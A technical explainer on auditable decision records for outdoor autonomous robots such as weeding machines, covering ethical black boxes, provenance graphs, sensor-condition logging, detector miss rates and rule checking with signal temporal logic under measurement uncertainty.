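# Auditable decision records for outdoor autonomous robots

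## What a decision record contains and what ordinary robot logs leave out

An outdoor autonomous robot moves and works outdoors without anyone steering it. Examples include a weeding machine in a vegetable field, a rover that inspects pipelines and a driverless haul truck in a mine. When such a robot stops for no apparent reason, or fails to stop, anyone trying to explain the event depends on the data it stored, and the law requires some systems to store such data. The data usually form a *telemetry log*, a stream of sensor values, positions and events with no links showing which of them led to which action. A *decision record* is a structured entry for one key action that links the evidence used, the rules checked, the action chosen and its outcome. So far, decision records exist mostly in research software, much of which has run only in simulation, on recorded data or indoors.

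### The control loop and the key action

A robot's software repeats a cycle. It reads sensors such as cameras, a satellite positioning receiver and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It uses the readings to estimate where the robot is and what is around it. It then plans a path or manoeuvre and sends commands to the motors and tools. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) describe much the same cycle in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* and acknowledge that it simplifies a complex set of connected systems.

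The steps are visible in OutdoorNav, Clearpath Robotics' navigation software for outdoor vehicles. Its components exchange messages through the widely used open-source Robot Operating System (ROS; the current version is ROS 2). Clearpath's *Autonomy API* lists messages that include the vehicle's estimated position and speed, a grid map that marks the surrounding space as free, occupied or unknown, a local plan for following the path, and the velocity command sent to the vehicle.

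In an invented example, a weeding robot drives at 1.5 m/s and decides 10 times a second, so it covers 15 cm per decision. It must stay at least 8 m from people while its tools run, and it detects a possible person 12 m ahead. If the person stands still, the robot covers the 4 m to that limit in about 2.7 seconds, or 26 decisions. If the person walks towards it at 1.4 m/s, the robot reaches the limit in about 1.4 seconds, or 13 decisions.

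Nearly all of the 36,000 decisions this robot makes in an hour are to carry on as before. A *key action* is one that changes what the robot may do to its surroundings: starting, stopping, entering an area, switching on a tool or handing over to a person. If a robot should have stopped but drove on, it took no key action, so a system that records only key actions would have no record of the decision that mattered most. Its designers therefore need another trigger for writing a record, such as a rule check with an uncertain result.

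### What a deployed outdoor logger keeps

Clearpath Robotics' *Execution Logger* describes the logger in OutdoorNav 1.0.0. Starting a mission usually creates a log, and a user can also start one by hand to cover several missions. The log holds the vehicle's position, speed and battery level, error messages, the events the software called during the run, and any images, video or audio. Events appear in green if they finished successfully, red if they finished with an error and blue if they have not finished. The user can download or delete a log, and purging it also removes the entry showing that it existed.

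Clearpath Robotics' *clearpath_logger_msgs/msg/Event Message* lists every field of a single event: time, sequence number, the path to a media file, the sensor's pose, latitude, longitude, heading, velocity, battery charge, an error code, the component that raised it, free-form tags and custom data. The enclosing log, described in Clearpath Robotics' *clearpath_logger_msgs/msg/EventLog Message*, adds start and end times, a unique identifier, the share of the battery used and the approximate distance driven. These fields are enough to trace a route or find a failing component, but the event format has no named field for a detected object, a rule, a verdict (the result of a rule check) or the reason for an action.

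Suppose the weeding robot kept a log of this kind and stopped 9 m from the person. The log would show the speed falling to zero at a known time and place, perhaps with a photograph of someone standing among the plants. A reader would likely assume that the robot stopped for the person, even if it stopped for another reason. According to Clearpath Robotics' documentation, OutdoorNav can also stop the vehicle when someone presses the emergency stop or when a sensor has sent no message for one second. A lidar that failed at that moment would produce much the same speed curve. An error entry could settle the question if some component wrote one, but nothing in the format links that entry to the stop.

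Much of the missing information exists on the vehicle while it drives. OutdoorNav's messages include the grid map that shows obstacles and a navigation state such as "replan" or "navigating around obstacle". Clearpath Robotics' *clearpath_logger_msgs/srv/RecordCustomEvent Service* (2026) specifies a function that lets an integrator write custom data and tags into the software's log. A team could therefore store decision records in the existing log, but it would have to define the fields itself and write the code that links a stop to the observation that caused it.

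Research loggers can have the same limit because they are designed to work on different robots. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a "robotic black box" that reads a configuration file listing the available data sources, converts their messages into a generic form and adds timestamps. Moving it to another robot should require only a new configuration and some filters for new interfaces. This portability depends on treating poses, motor currents and detections alike, as timestamped values.

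### From the flight recorder to the ethical black box

All such devices are modelled on the aircraft flight data recorder, introduced for larger aircraft in 1958. Winfield and colleagues recount that early recorders kept the time, navigation data, the positions of control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings. Airliners also carry a second recorder for the cockpit conversation, which gives investigators some idea of what the crew believed. A robot without a driver produces no comparable record unless its designers build in a way to make one.

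In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry a black box that continuously records sensor data and relevant internal status data. A few months earlier, in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), Winfield had argued that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) specified what to record for Pepper, an indoor social robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. Their list includes telemetry such as sampled camera images and sound, accelerometer and touch readings, demanded and actual motor positions, speech and screen output, battery level, network status and location. It also includes the high-level decisions of the robot's AI, which are not telemetry.

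The 2022 draft open standard defined a data format for the idea. One record describes the robot, another describes the data store, and a fixed number hold operational data. When the store is full, the newest record overwrites the oldest, as in aircraft and cars. A flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. The draft gives decisions their own field, with a four-digit code and space for a reason. But the field is optional, so a recorder could satisfy the draft without storing any decisions. Even when the field is used, the reason may be left empty, and the manufacturer chooses what the codes mean.

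The standard's sample record, for a small wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors, includes sensor readings and a reason for the robot's decision but doesn't link them. The sixth sensor reads 0.23, the other seven read between 0.05 and 0.15, and the decision field gives "obstacle detected" as the reason for a turn. A reader can guess that the sixth sensor caused the turn. With an *evidence link*, a pointer from a claim to the stored sensor data that supports it, the reader would not have to guess.

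Recording intervals can also be too long for a fast robot. Winfield and colleagues suggest writing motor and short-range sensor values every 2 seconds by default and camera images about every 10 seconds. The weeding robot would travel 15 m between two images, farther than its distance from the person when it first detected them. They had slower machines in mind, and Winfield called the draft incomplete in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). By then, he and his colleagues had tested model recorders on two robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

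### What the newer designs add

The most explicit definition of a decision record comes from Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, which presents a framework called TRACE. Each detected object gets an entry

*e* = ⟨id, class, pose, **c**, *S*⟩,

where **c** holds the confidence for each possible class and *S* is the evidence: a set of triples (*s*, *w*, *r*) that name a sensor, its weight in the detection and the region of space concerned. A graph then ties inferred states, such as "aisle blocked", to the observations behind them. The chosen action has its own structure,

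*a\** = ⟨command, alternatives, rationale, counterfactuals⟩,

in which the counterfactuals are conditions under which the robot would have acted differently. The complete record consists of the time, the detected objects, the graph, the action, any warning flags and a measure of how far the actual behaviour departed from the intended one.

In one of Temel's runs, a simulated warehouse robot detects a worker at 1.5 m and stops, and the stated reason is a collision risk of 0.70. According to the record, the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2.0 m away, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. A reviewer can compare these thresholds with the safety rules without rerunning the software.

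The evidence for the framework is weak. Temel tested it on 500 decision cycles in a Python simulation and counted a decision as reconstructable if the log contained an action, alternatives and a rationale. This measures only whether the fields are filled, so a wrong rationale would score as well as a right one. Temel reports a result of 98.1%, but also reports that 23 of the 500 records were not fully reconstructable, which would make it 95.4%. Temel estimated the scores for rival methods without running those methods.

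*CoreSense* (2026) retrieves earlier episodes to support a robot's decisions. Its records contain hashes of the input and the configuration. A hash is a short digest that changes when the data change, so a reviewer can check which data and settings the software used. TRACE's definition has no named place for the configuration. However, *CoreSense* sends no commands to hardware, and its records end with the decision, before any outcome. A record for a working outdoor machine needs the hashes as well as the commands sent and their outcome.

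### Checking before, during and after the action

The ethical black box is designed to receive data and send nothing back, so that it cannot disturb the robot. This makes it directly useful only after an incident. Software can check the evidence and rules in a decision record earlier, while the outcome can still change.

A *gate* is a component that must permit an action before the robot takes it, and it can refuse the action or require more evidence. *PIER* (2026), a gate for robot arms that has so far been studied only as software, returns "proceed", "re-observe" or "safe stop" and stores the evidence identifiers and reasons. An arm can often hold still while it looks again, but the weeding robot travels another 15 cm with every further look. If a gate only refuses a new manoeuvre, the robot continues the old one with its tools turning.

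A *runtime monitor* checks events against the rules while the robot acts. It can stop the action early or hand control to a simpler backup controller, but it cannot undo the distance the robot has already travelled. Temel objects that such monitors detect a breach without documenting how the robot came close to one.

After an incident, the record can change only what happens next, on that robot and on others with the same software. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021), which presents a draft standard on transparency, argues that investigators need the events leading up to the accident and, ideally, details of the internal decision process. The record is seldom their only source. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb et al., 2024) describes a staged accident in which volunteer investigators weighed the logged data alongside witness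 accounts.

### What is different outdoors

Dust, rain and low sun usually degrade a sensor's data rather than switch the sensor off, and degradation is harder to record than an outage. Temel's simulation includes sensor outages at set rates, 2% for the lidar and 12% for the camera. A camera with a dusty lens, however, still delivers images, and the detector still assigns confidence values to them. *PIER* mentions severely obscured scenes in which a vision model's maximum confidence was still 0.926 to 0.938 and a downstream rule let the robot continue. The raw outputs could not be recovered, and the paper offers the case only as motivation. Still, the case suggests that an outdoor robot's decision record should include the sensor's condition alongside the detection confidence.

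Satellite positions drift near trees and buildings, and sometimes the signal disappears. The vehicle then falls back on dead reckoning, which adds up its movements from the last known position and accumulates error. OutdoorNav reports its positioning accuracy and whether it is dead reckoning. The weeding robot measures its distance from a person directly with lidar, so position errors don't affect rules about that distance. But it can follow a rule against entering the strip beside a footpath only as accurately as it knows its own position.

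Remote fields and mines may have no network coverage, so the robot has to store the record on board until a connection returns, and the record may be lost with the machine. Storage and computing also use the same battery as the wheels. The people nearby are often passers-by who haven't been briefed, and their images end up in the evidence.

*Robot Accident Investigation* describes a fictional indoor case that combines two of these problems. A care robot with damaged sensors and an unreliable connection fails to raise the alarm when its owner falls. Its recorder contains signs of both faults but no trace of the fall. Better links between fields would not have helped, because no working sensor had registered the fall.

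### An empty record for the weeding robot

The robot cannot fill in its record all at once. When it detects the possible person it has the evidence and can check its rule; how the action ended becomes known only seconds later. Before any entry, the record looks like this:

| Field | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Record number and time | The place of this entry in the sequence, and the clock that supplied the time |
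| Key action | The kind of action at issue, such as stopping or switching off the tools |
| Evidence links | Pointers to the lidar scan and camera image behind "possible person, 12 m" |
| Provenance | The sensor, process and software version that produced each piece of data, and when |
| Estimate | Type of object, distance and confidence; the robot's own position and its likely error |
| Sensor condition | Signs of dust, rain, glare or missing messages |
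| Rule check | The 8 m rule, in the version then in force, and the values compared with it |
| Verdict | Satisfied, violated or undecided |
| Action chosen and reason | The selected command and the grounds for it |
| Alternatives | Other options, such as slowing down, and what would have led to them |
| Gate response | Permission, refusal or a request for another look |
| Execution trace | The command sent, what the machine did and how the action ended |
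| Digest of the previous record | A short value that helps to reveal later changes |

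## Recording what the robot perceived

The weeding robot can fill in the first fields of its record once its software produces a claim such as "person, 12 m, confidence 0.7". The software reaches that claim through several processing steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the claim wrong even when the sensor data is good. The record needs something from every step, because the claim alone doesn't show whether a dirty lens, an old calibration or a poorly trained detector caused the error.

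### From raw frame to claim

*Using perception cues for context-aware navigation in dynamic outdoor environments* (Wigness, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) describes a small unmanned vehicle that changes how it drives based on what it detects. Its software uses lidar and camera data to map obstacles and detect people. The vehicle adapts to the terrain by default, follows social conventions near pedestrians, and switches to covert movement when it detects people with rifles. A wrong classification can therefore lead to the wrong behaviour.

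On the weeding robot, the chain begins with a raw frame, which is one camera image or lidar sweep. The record needs the sensor's identity and settings, the time of capture and a digest of the raw data. The time must be when the sensor took the frame, because the software may process it noticeably later. When the person is walking towards the moving robot, the gap between them shrinks by 29 cm in a tenth of a second, so software that pairs a camera image with a lidar scan from one decision earlier misplaces the person by that much. A reviewer can use the digest to check whether the archived image is the one the detector processed, but not whether mud on the lens obscured the view.

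Calibration data relate the camera's pixels to directions in space, and the camera's position to the lidar's. The weeding robot needs both because it gets the class ("person") from the camera and the distance from the lidar. Its software has to find the lidar points that fall inside the box around the person in the camera image. If a knock has turned the camera by 1°, the box is off by 21 cm at 12 m, which may be enough to include plants behind the person. If the record identifies the calibration file, a reviewer can repeat this matching with a corrected file.

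Some machines measure distance with a stereo camera instead. It works out the distance *Z* from the shift *d* of a point between its two images, given the focal length *f* and the spacing *B* between the lenses:

*Z* = *fB* / *d*, so a small error Δ*d* in the shift gives Δ*Z* ≈ *Z*² Δ*d* / (*fB*).

The error in a stereo camera's distance estimate grows with the square of the distance. For a camera with a hypothetical *fB* (focal length times baseline) of 60 pixel-metres, a quarter-pixel matching error changes the estimate by 7 cm at 4 m and by 60 cm at 12 m. In *Outdoor Characterization and Geometry-Aware Error Modelling of an RGB-D Stereo Camera*, Rossi, Cioccolo and colleagues (2025) tested one stereo camera on an Italian farm at distances of 4 to 16 m, in noon sun and under cloud at sunset. They used a flat panel of one square metre as the target and did not test the camera on people.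 After they fitted a separate correction for each combination of light and camera settings, root-mean-square errors of 0.46 to 0.64 m remained. A reviewer could apply such a correction to a past distance estimate only if the record contained the camera settings, the light level and the object's angle from the centre of the image.

The detector, a neural network, then draws boxes around possible objects and gives each a class and a score between 0 and 1. A digest of the network's weights identifies it more reliably than its name. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) describes a simulated paddy-field tractor whose detector cannot pass standard benchmarks, because the team trained it on images of only 192 × 192 pixels and its boxes came out too small. The team expects training at 512 × 512 to fix this but hasn't done it yet. The old and new networks could easily have the same name, but their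 digests would differ.

The record also needs the threshold below which the software discards a box. A lower threshold finds more people but raises more false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures this trade-off for a road-camera detector. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the detector kept misses within a fixed limit, but false alarms ranged from 1.6 to 117 per image. If the threshold is 0.30, a box with a score of 0.29 is lost unless the software also stores the candidates it narrowly rejected. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that a person is there. The same paper uses a separate step to estimate such probabilities from the detector's outputs.

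A tracker links detections in successive frames into one object with an identity, a position and a speed. Trackers commonly keep an object for a few frames after the detector has lost it, so "person, 12 m" may be based on an image captured several decisions earlier. The record should therefore list the detections that support each tracked object and the time of the latest one.

### A provenance graph for one claim

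The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published a general model for this kind of history in 2013 under the name PROV. An *entity* in PROV is a thing with some fixed properties, such as an image or a calibration file. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities; one run of the detector is an example. An *agent* bears responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Named relations connect them, mostly pointing from a result back to its origin. For the weeding robot's claim, the graph could contain these connections:

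| From | PROV relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Claim "person, 12 m, confidence 0.7" | wasDerivedFrom | Track 31 as it stood at 10:14:07.4 |
| Track 31 at that time | wasGeneratedBy | Tracking step |
| Tracking step | used | Camera box 2, lidar scan 977, calibration file of 3 May |
| Camera box 2 | wasGeneratedBy | Detector run |
| Detector run | used | Camera image 4812, network weights 3.2, threshold 0.30 |
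| Detector run | wasAssociatedWith | Detection software |
| Detection software | actedOnBehalfOf | The farm that operates the robot |
| Camera image 4812 | wasAttributedTo | Front camera |

An evidence link connects the claim directly to image 4812 and scan 977, and the graph adds the steps in between. Temel's TRACE format covers part of this by listing the sensors and regions behind each detection. An entity's defining properties must stay fixed, but track 31's position keeps changing, so the track needs a new entity for each moment at which the record refers to it.

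In the graph, "used" records that the detector run had the image as input, but not which pixels led to the box. PROV also has no standard attribute for confidence, so each developer has to add one. The robot's own software writes the graph, so the graph can be well formed and still contain a false entry, for example if a programming error inserts the name of last year's calibration file.

A claim that the path is clear is harder to link, because there is no box to point to. Its evidence is the whole frame and the area the sensors could cover. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an earlier autonomous tractor with a lidar and a stereo camera. The tractor's obstacle detection had blind spots under the forward sensors, at the sides and at the rear. On such a machine, a "clear" entry has little value unless it specifies which area was clear.

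### The TraceBot tracing framework

*Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum et al., 2025) describes a laboratory system that already records perception at this level of detail. The system uses a "semantic execution tracing" framework from TraceBot, an EU-funded project on robots that test the sterility of medical products. The framework's perception software, RoboKudo, arranges vision methods in a tree. Each method does one job, such as detecting an object or estimating its pose, and adds its result to a data structure that later methods can read. Other nodes in the tree control which method runs next. The trace can therefore include which methods ran, in what order and with what intermediate results. It also includes confidence scores, estimated positions of objects relative to one another and the reasons for choosing a method.

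This matters most when the first method does badly. Transparent containers are difficult for cameras, so one method may return a low confidence and the software then tries another. The trace keeps both the weak first result and the final one. On the weeding robot, low sun might reduce the camera's score for a person to 0.35, and the software would then use the shape of a lidar cluster instead. If the record contained only the final label, "person", a reader couldn't tell how close the camera came to missing them.

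The framework also simulates the expected result of an action and compares it with what the sensors register afterwards. This requires a detailed virtual copy of the workplace, which is easier to build for a laboratory bench than for a field of moving plants. The trace can show that a neural network produced a box with a score of 0.35 but not why, so Alt and colleagues overstate when they write that the framework documents the robot's reasoning completely and eliminates the black-box problem. They also hypothesize that such logs may increase trust.

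For an evaluation, they refer to *RobAuditor* (Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues, 2025), which describes the part of the framework that checks whether actions succeeded and writes the audit trail. It presents a proof of concept on three robot platforms. In the main demonstration, a robot fails to grasp a canister because someone has moved it, the failure appears in the audit trail, and a recovery plan lets the robot finish the job. The paper does not measure how accurate or complete the traces are, or how much time and storage they require. Kenghagho and colleagues call the project's data very sparse.

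Their published algorithm also shows why a record should keep individual results. It merges several checks by multiplying their confidences. If four checks each return "succeeded" with a confidence of 0.8, the product is about 0.41, which is below 0.5, so the merged result is "failed" with a confidence of 0.59. The algorithm then collects explanations only from the checks that agree with the merged result. None do in this case, so the audit trail would contain a failure with no explanation.

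### Recording the condition of the sensors

Laboratory robots don't usually have mud on their lenses. Outdoors, the software also has to fill in the record's sensor-condition field.

Fairly simple checks can detect a covered lens. In *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016), software examined the brightness distribution of raw images from a stereo camera made by CLAAS, a manufacturer of farm machinery. If the values fell outside the expected range, it raised an error and stopped analysing the images. It also looked for a white square with a black cross placed in the camera's view. The checks were fairly robust, but the researchers could still create situations in which the software accepted wrong results.

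MIRMI's *ICRA 2025*, a news item from a robotics institute in Munich, describes a more recent approach, a model trained to detect image problems caused by dirt, raindrops or fog on the camera lenses of autonomous tractors. It achieved about 98% accuracy in predefined hazardous scenarios, but the team had difficulty generating realistic low-quality images, so that accuracy may not hold for real mud. Each camera needs its own entry for these checks, because in the simulations in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), a fault in one camera of a stereo pair was enough to impair the detectors severely.

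Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain* recommends filtering out poor data before any detector processes them. This should reduce false detections, but it also removes evidence. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports an experiment with a lidar dust filter. When the lidar reports the strongest echo of each laser pulse, dense dust near the sensor can dominate the scan. The filter then deletes points above the ground that reflect little light, as dust does. The cones and mannequin behind the dust reflected enough to survive the filter, but a person in dark, dusty overalls might not. The record should therefore contain the lidar's echo mode, the filter's cutoff and the number of points it deleted.

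Dust and rain at the site also belong in the record. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes describing farm conditions in layers. In one of its examples, a tractor passes an autonomous combine harvester, trailing a dense cloud of dust. A log of only the harvester's actions would not include the source of that dust. In another example, the autonomous function switches off only in heavy rain or dense fog. To check later whether it should have switched off, a reviewer needs the estimated rainfall or visibility and the source of the estimate, such as an onboard sensor or a weather service.

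The record needs to include the estimated position error, whether the robot was using dead reckoning, and for how long. Simulations are a poor guide to these values. The simulation in *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor*, for example, leaves out satellite signals reflected by a wet canopy, wheels slipping in mud, and engine vibration, all of which can distort a position estimate.

An empty list of detections can mean that the detector processed an image and found nobody, or that the sensor dropped out and no image arrived. If both produce the same entry, a disconnected camera creates a long series of "clear" entries. Storing the time of each sensor's last message prevents this.

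### How often detectors miss people outdoors

A reviewer judging a claim made in dust or haze needs to know how much those conditions raise the miss rate. *AegisBench* (2026) provides such figures for aerial search and rescue. It tests how well three widely used detectors find people in clean images and in images with graded levels of corruption. The miss rates below are one minus the published recall, which is the share of people the detector found.

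| Image condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.1% | 11.2% | 10.9% |
| Smoke or haze, level 1 | 18.9% | 22.1% | 19.0% |
| Smoke or haze, level 2 | 37.5% | 38.5% | 33.3% |
| Glare from water, level 1 | 15.8% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Glare from water, level 3 | 37.1% | 35.4% | 33.4% |

Average precision, the usual summary score, understates this loss because it combines results over many thresholds. For RT-DETR, level 1 haze reduced that score only from 0.929 to 0.870, while the share of people missed nearly doubled. The percentages won't apply to a weeding robot, which sees people from the side and much closer, but the pattern is a reason to doubt any single miss rate a manufacturer measured in clear weather.

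Ground-level studies are closer to the weeding robot's situation but measure other things. In the forest recordings of *Viking Hill Dataset* (2026), a camera-based detector's recall for tree trunks fell by about 8% when the vegetation was high. Leaves hid some of the trunks, and sunshine increased the contrast in the images. For *RB-Dust* (2023), researchers mounted a camera on a fixed boom and drove a tractor under it, so they could photograph the same scene with and without farm dust. A similar setup with people in the scene could be used to measure how often a detector misses them in dust, although a fixed camera doesn't shake like one on a moving machine.

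ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), from a British network on the regulation of farm robots, sets out a test that uses dummies and real adults in light, dark and high-visibility clothing, some of them partly hidden. Moving obstacles enter the robot's path 5 seconds before it arrives. At 1.5 m/s the weeding robot would be 7.5 m away, inside its 8 m limit, so this trial could show how quickly it reacts but not whether it keeps its distance. The procedure allows the robot to stand still throughout, so the test can leave out vibration and dust from the robot's own wheels. Onboard logging is optional. None of these studies shows how often a moving farm machine misses people in dust, rain or low sun.

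### What a "clear" entry leaves open

Roboticists call a robot's internal estimate of its surroundings its *belief*. A decision record preserves the belief and the data behind it, but the belief can be wrong. A false alarm at least leaves a claim that someone can check, but *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that "a miss leaves no trace at run time".

Suppose a person is present at 1 in 1,000 of the weeding robot's decisions and the detector misses 2% of people. When nobody is there, it correctly returns "clear" 99% of the time. In a million decisions, a person is present at 1,000, and the detector misses 20 of those. Nobody is present at the other 999,000, and 989,010 of them produce "clear". The chance that a person is there despite a "clear" entry is

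P(person | clear) = (0.001 × 0.02) / (0.001 × 0.02 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 1 / 49,500.

Even at this low rate, a robot that makes 36,000 decisions an hour would write a false "clear" every 83 minutes on average. A reviewer cannot tell the 20 false entries from the 989,010 correct ones by the claim alone. If haze raised the miss rate to 38% and nothing else changed, the chance that a "clear" is false would rise to about 1 in 2,600. A reviewer can apply the higher figure only if the record shows that there was haze.

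Checking ten frames a second does not solve the problem, because whatever makes the detector miss a person in one frame will probably make it miss them in the next. The robot moves only 15 cm between frames, so the person is still behind the same plant, in front of the same low sun and behind the same smear on the lens. If every frame had an independent 2% chance of missing the person, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.02¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. In an extreme case, though, the detector misses 1 person in 50 in every frame, because plants hide them, and never misses anyone else. If all encounters last equally long, the miss rate per frame is still 2%, but the chance of missing a given person ten times in a row is also 2%.

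The miss rate per encounter is more useful than the rate per frame. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) takes this approach for a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people. The paper models the probability that the robot fails to detect a person in time to act. An earlier analysis had found that the risk was greatest when someone approached from the side while the robot was changing rows.

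If the robot has kept its raw data, a person or a newer detector can look at the scene again. The software must keep frames from "clear" decisions too, since those frames contain the missed people. Raw images take up far more space than the claims, so the robot may be able to keep only a selection. A random selection is inefficient because, with the numbers above, a reviewer would have to look at about 49,500 "clear" frames to find one miss. It is better to save frames when certain events occur. If the detector first finds a person 9 m ahead in an open field, that person was probably in view a second earlier, so the software can save the preceding frames. Fraunhofer IESE suggests treating a person's unexpected disappearance from the robot's picture of the scene as a sign of poor perception, which could be another trigger. Neither trigger helps if the detector never finds the person.

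A second type of sensor can help there. In the data from *Viking Hill Dataset*, the lidar registered tree trunks about as consistently where the camera-based detector missed them as where it found them. If the weeding robot's lidar registers an upright object where the camera-based detector's output is "clear", a reviewer can search the record for that contradiction. If one sensor misses 2% of people and another independently misses 30%, together they would miss only 0.6%.

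However, several sensors can fail for the same reason. *Sem-RaDiff* (2025) shows mud severely blocking both the camera and the lidar on a farm robot. According to *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, cameras and lidar can both fail to detect partly hidden objects. *A Survey of Environmental Perception for Unmanned Ground Agricultural Machinery* describes radar as resilient to rain, snow and fog. Mud hardly affected the radar in *Sem-RaDiff*, but it produced many misses and false alarms even when clean. If a record treated every radar echo as contradicting the other sensors, reviewers would have to check many echoes that came from plants.

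During trials, sensors outside the robot can provide an independent record to check its perception against. *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing* describes sensor stations placed in a triangle around 2.6 hectares of a harvested field, which tracked a farm robot as it drove at up to 20 km/h. The researchers compared these tracks with the positions the robot had logged. If such stations could also track people, who are much harder to detect than the 5.5 m long robot, they would show which of a robot's "clear" entries were wrong.

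## Checking rules and recording the result

Once the weeding robot has recorded "person, 12 m, confidence 0.7", it can check that entry against its rule about people. A farm worker can understand "Keep 8 m from people while tools run", but software needs an exact definition of what to measure. The comparison is only a subtraction, so most of the work is in writing the definitions.

### Turning the sentence into a rule

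From here on, the distance runs from the robot's front edge to the nearest lidar point on the person. Measuring from a lidar mounted behind that edge would overstate the robot's margin. If the lidar sits 1.5 m behind the edge, a reading of 12 m leaves only 10.5 m between the edge and the person, so the robot has 2.5 m to spare instead of 4 m.

The word "person" in a rule has to match the labels that the detector produces. *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* (Mortimer, Hagmanns et al., 2023) describes off-road images and lidar scans with separate labels for a person and a rider. With a detector trained on those labels, a rule that covers only "person" wouldn't apply to someone on a bicycle. The rule also needs its own confidence threshold. If it covers only detections that score at least 0.5, it won't apply to a person detected at 0.35 in low sun, even though the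 detection is in the record.

"While tools run" is ambiguous too, because a blade keeps turning for a moment after the motor switches off, so the rule should use the measured rotation, not the last command. A version precise enough to program might require every object labelled "person" or "rider" with a score of at least 0.30 to be at least 8.0 m away whenever the tool shaft turns. Whoever approves the rule is also approving these choices of measurement, labels and thresholds.

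### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about values that change over time. Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, build every rule from four forms:

φ ::= μ(*x*) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ U[*a*,*b*] ψ

The first is a condition on the measured values *x*, such as *d* − 8 ≥ 0 for a distance *d*. The others are "not", "and", and "φ holds until ψ does, between *a* and *b* seconds from now". Rule authors can derive "or", "if … then", "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) from these. The weeding robot's rule becomes

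□ (tools running → *d* − 8 ≥ 0).

Each rule also has a numerical margin, which researchers call its robustness. A positive margin means that the values satisfy the rule with that much to spare, and a negative one shows how badly they violate it, as *SENTIL* (2026) explains. Software calculates the margin from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Form | Margin |
|---|---|
| Condition μ(*x*) ≥ 0 | The value of μ(*x*) |
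| Not φ | The margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two margins |
| Always φ | The smallest margin of φ in the time window |
| Eventually φ | The largest margin of φ in the time window |
| φ until ψ | For each moment in the window, the smaller of ψ's margin then and φ's smallest margin up to then; the largest of these results counts |

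At 12 m the margin is 12 − 8 = 4 m. If the person stands still, the margin after *t* seconds is 4 − 1.5*t*, which reaches zero after about 2.7 s. Baird and colleagues count the rule as satisfied when the margin is exactly zero, which fits "at least 8 m". Some other researchers leave that case undefined.

The result of a check depends on the time window as well as the distance. If the robot predicts its own movement and checks that the rule always holds over the next 2 seconds, the smallest margin is 1 m and the rule is satisfied. Over the next 3 seconds, the smallest margin is −0.5 m, a predicted violation. The rule has to specify how far ahead the robot looks, and the record has to show whether a margin was measured or predicted.

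"Tools running" is either true or false, so it has no margin in metres. Suppose the software codes it as +1 for on and −1 for off. The rule "if the tools run, then *d* is at least 8" is equivalent to "the tools are off, or *d* is at least 8", so its margin is the larger of the two parts' margins. With the tools on and a person 5 m away, these are −1 for the tools and −3 for the distance, so the rule's margin is −1. This correctly shows a violation but understates the 3 m shortfall. Coding the tools as ±100 gives the right margin of −3 m, but with the tools off the margin is then +100, which is unrelated to distance. The simplest remedy is to store the distance margin separately.

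### When the verdict should be "undecided"

A margin of 4 m is only as exact as the measured distance. If the range error is up to 1 m either way, the true distance lies between 11 and 13 m, and the margin between 3 and 5 m. Baird and colleagues carry such intervals through the formula. The verdict is "true" if the whole resulting interval is at or above zero, "false" if all of it is below zero, and undefined otherwise.

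The weeding robot therefore definitely satisfies the rule at a measured distance of 9 m or more, and definitely violates it below 7 m. Between these distances the verdict should be "undecided". At 1.5 m/s the robot crosses this zone in 1.3 seconds, or about 13 decisions. A system that allowed only yes or no would record a measured 8.2 m as satisfying the rule, even though the person might be only 7.2 m away. Many existing monitors work this way. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) names three tools, TeSSLa, Striver and Copilot, that don't explicitly model sensor uncertainty and may therefore return verdicts with false confidence.

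Baird and colleagues prove that the true margin always lies inside the calculated interval, but only if each true input lies inside its own interval, which is a strong condition. The stereo camera that Rossi and colleagues tested on a farm still had root-mean-square errors of around half a metre after correction. If such errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 m, about 1 reading in 10 would be off by more than 1 m. The record should therefore include the error bound and its source.

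Intervals can also be wider than necessary. Suppose the robot's position and the mapped position of a fence post share a satellite positioning error of up to 1 m. The shared error doesn't affect the distance between them, but interval arithmetic treats the two errors as unrelated and gives the distance an error of up to 2 m. The check then returns "undecided" even though the robot had enough information for a firm verdict. *pacSTL* (2025) cites this problem as a reason to look for other methods. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* uses geometric shapes that can represent shared errors, in a monitor called RLola.

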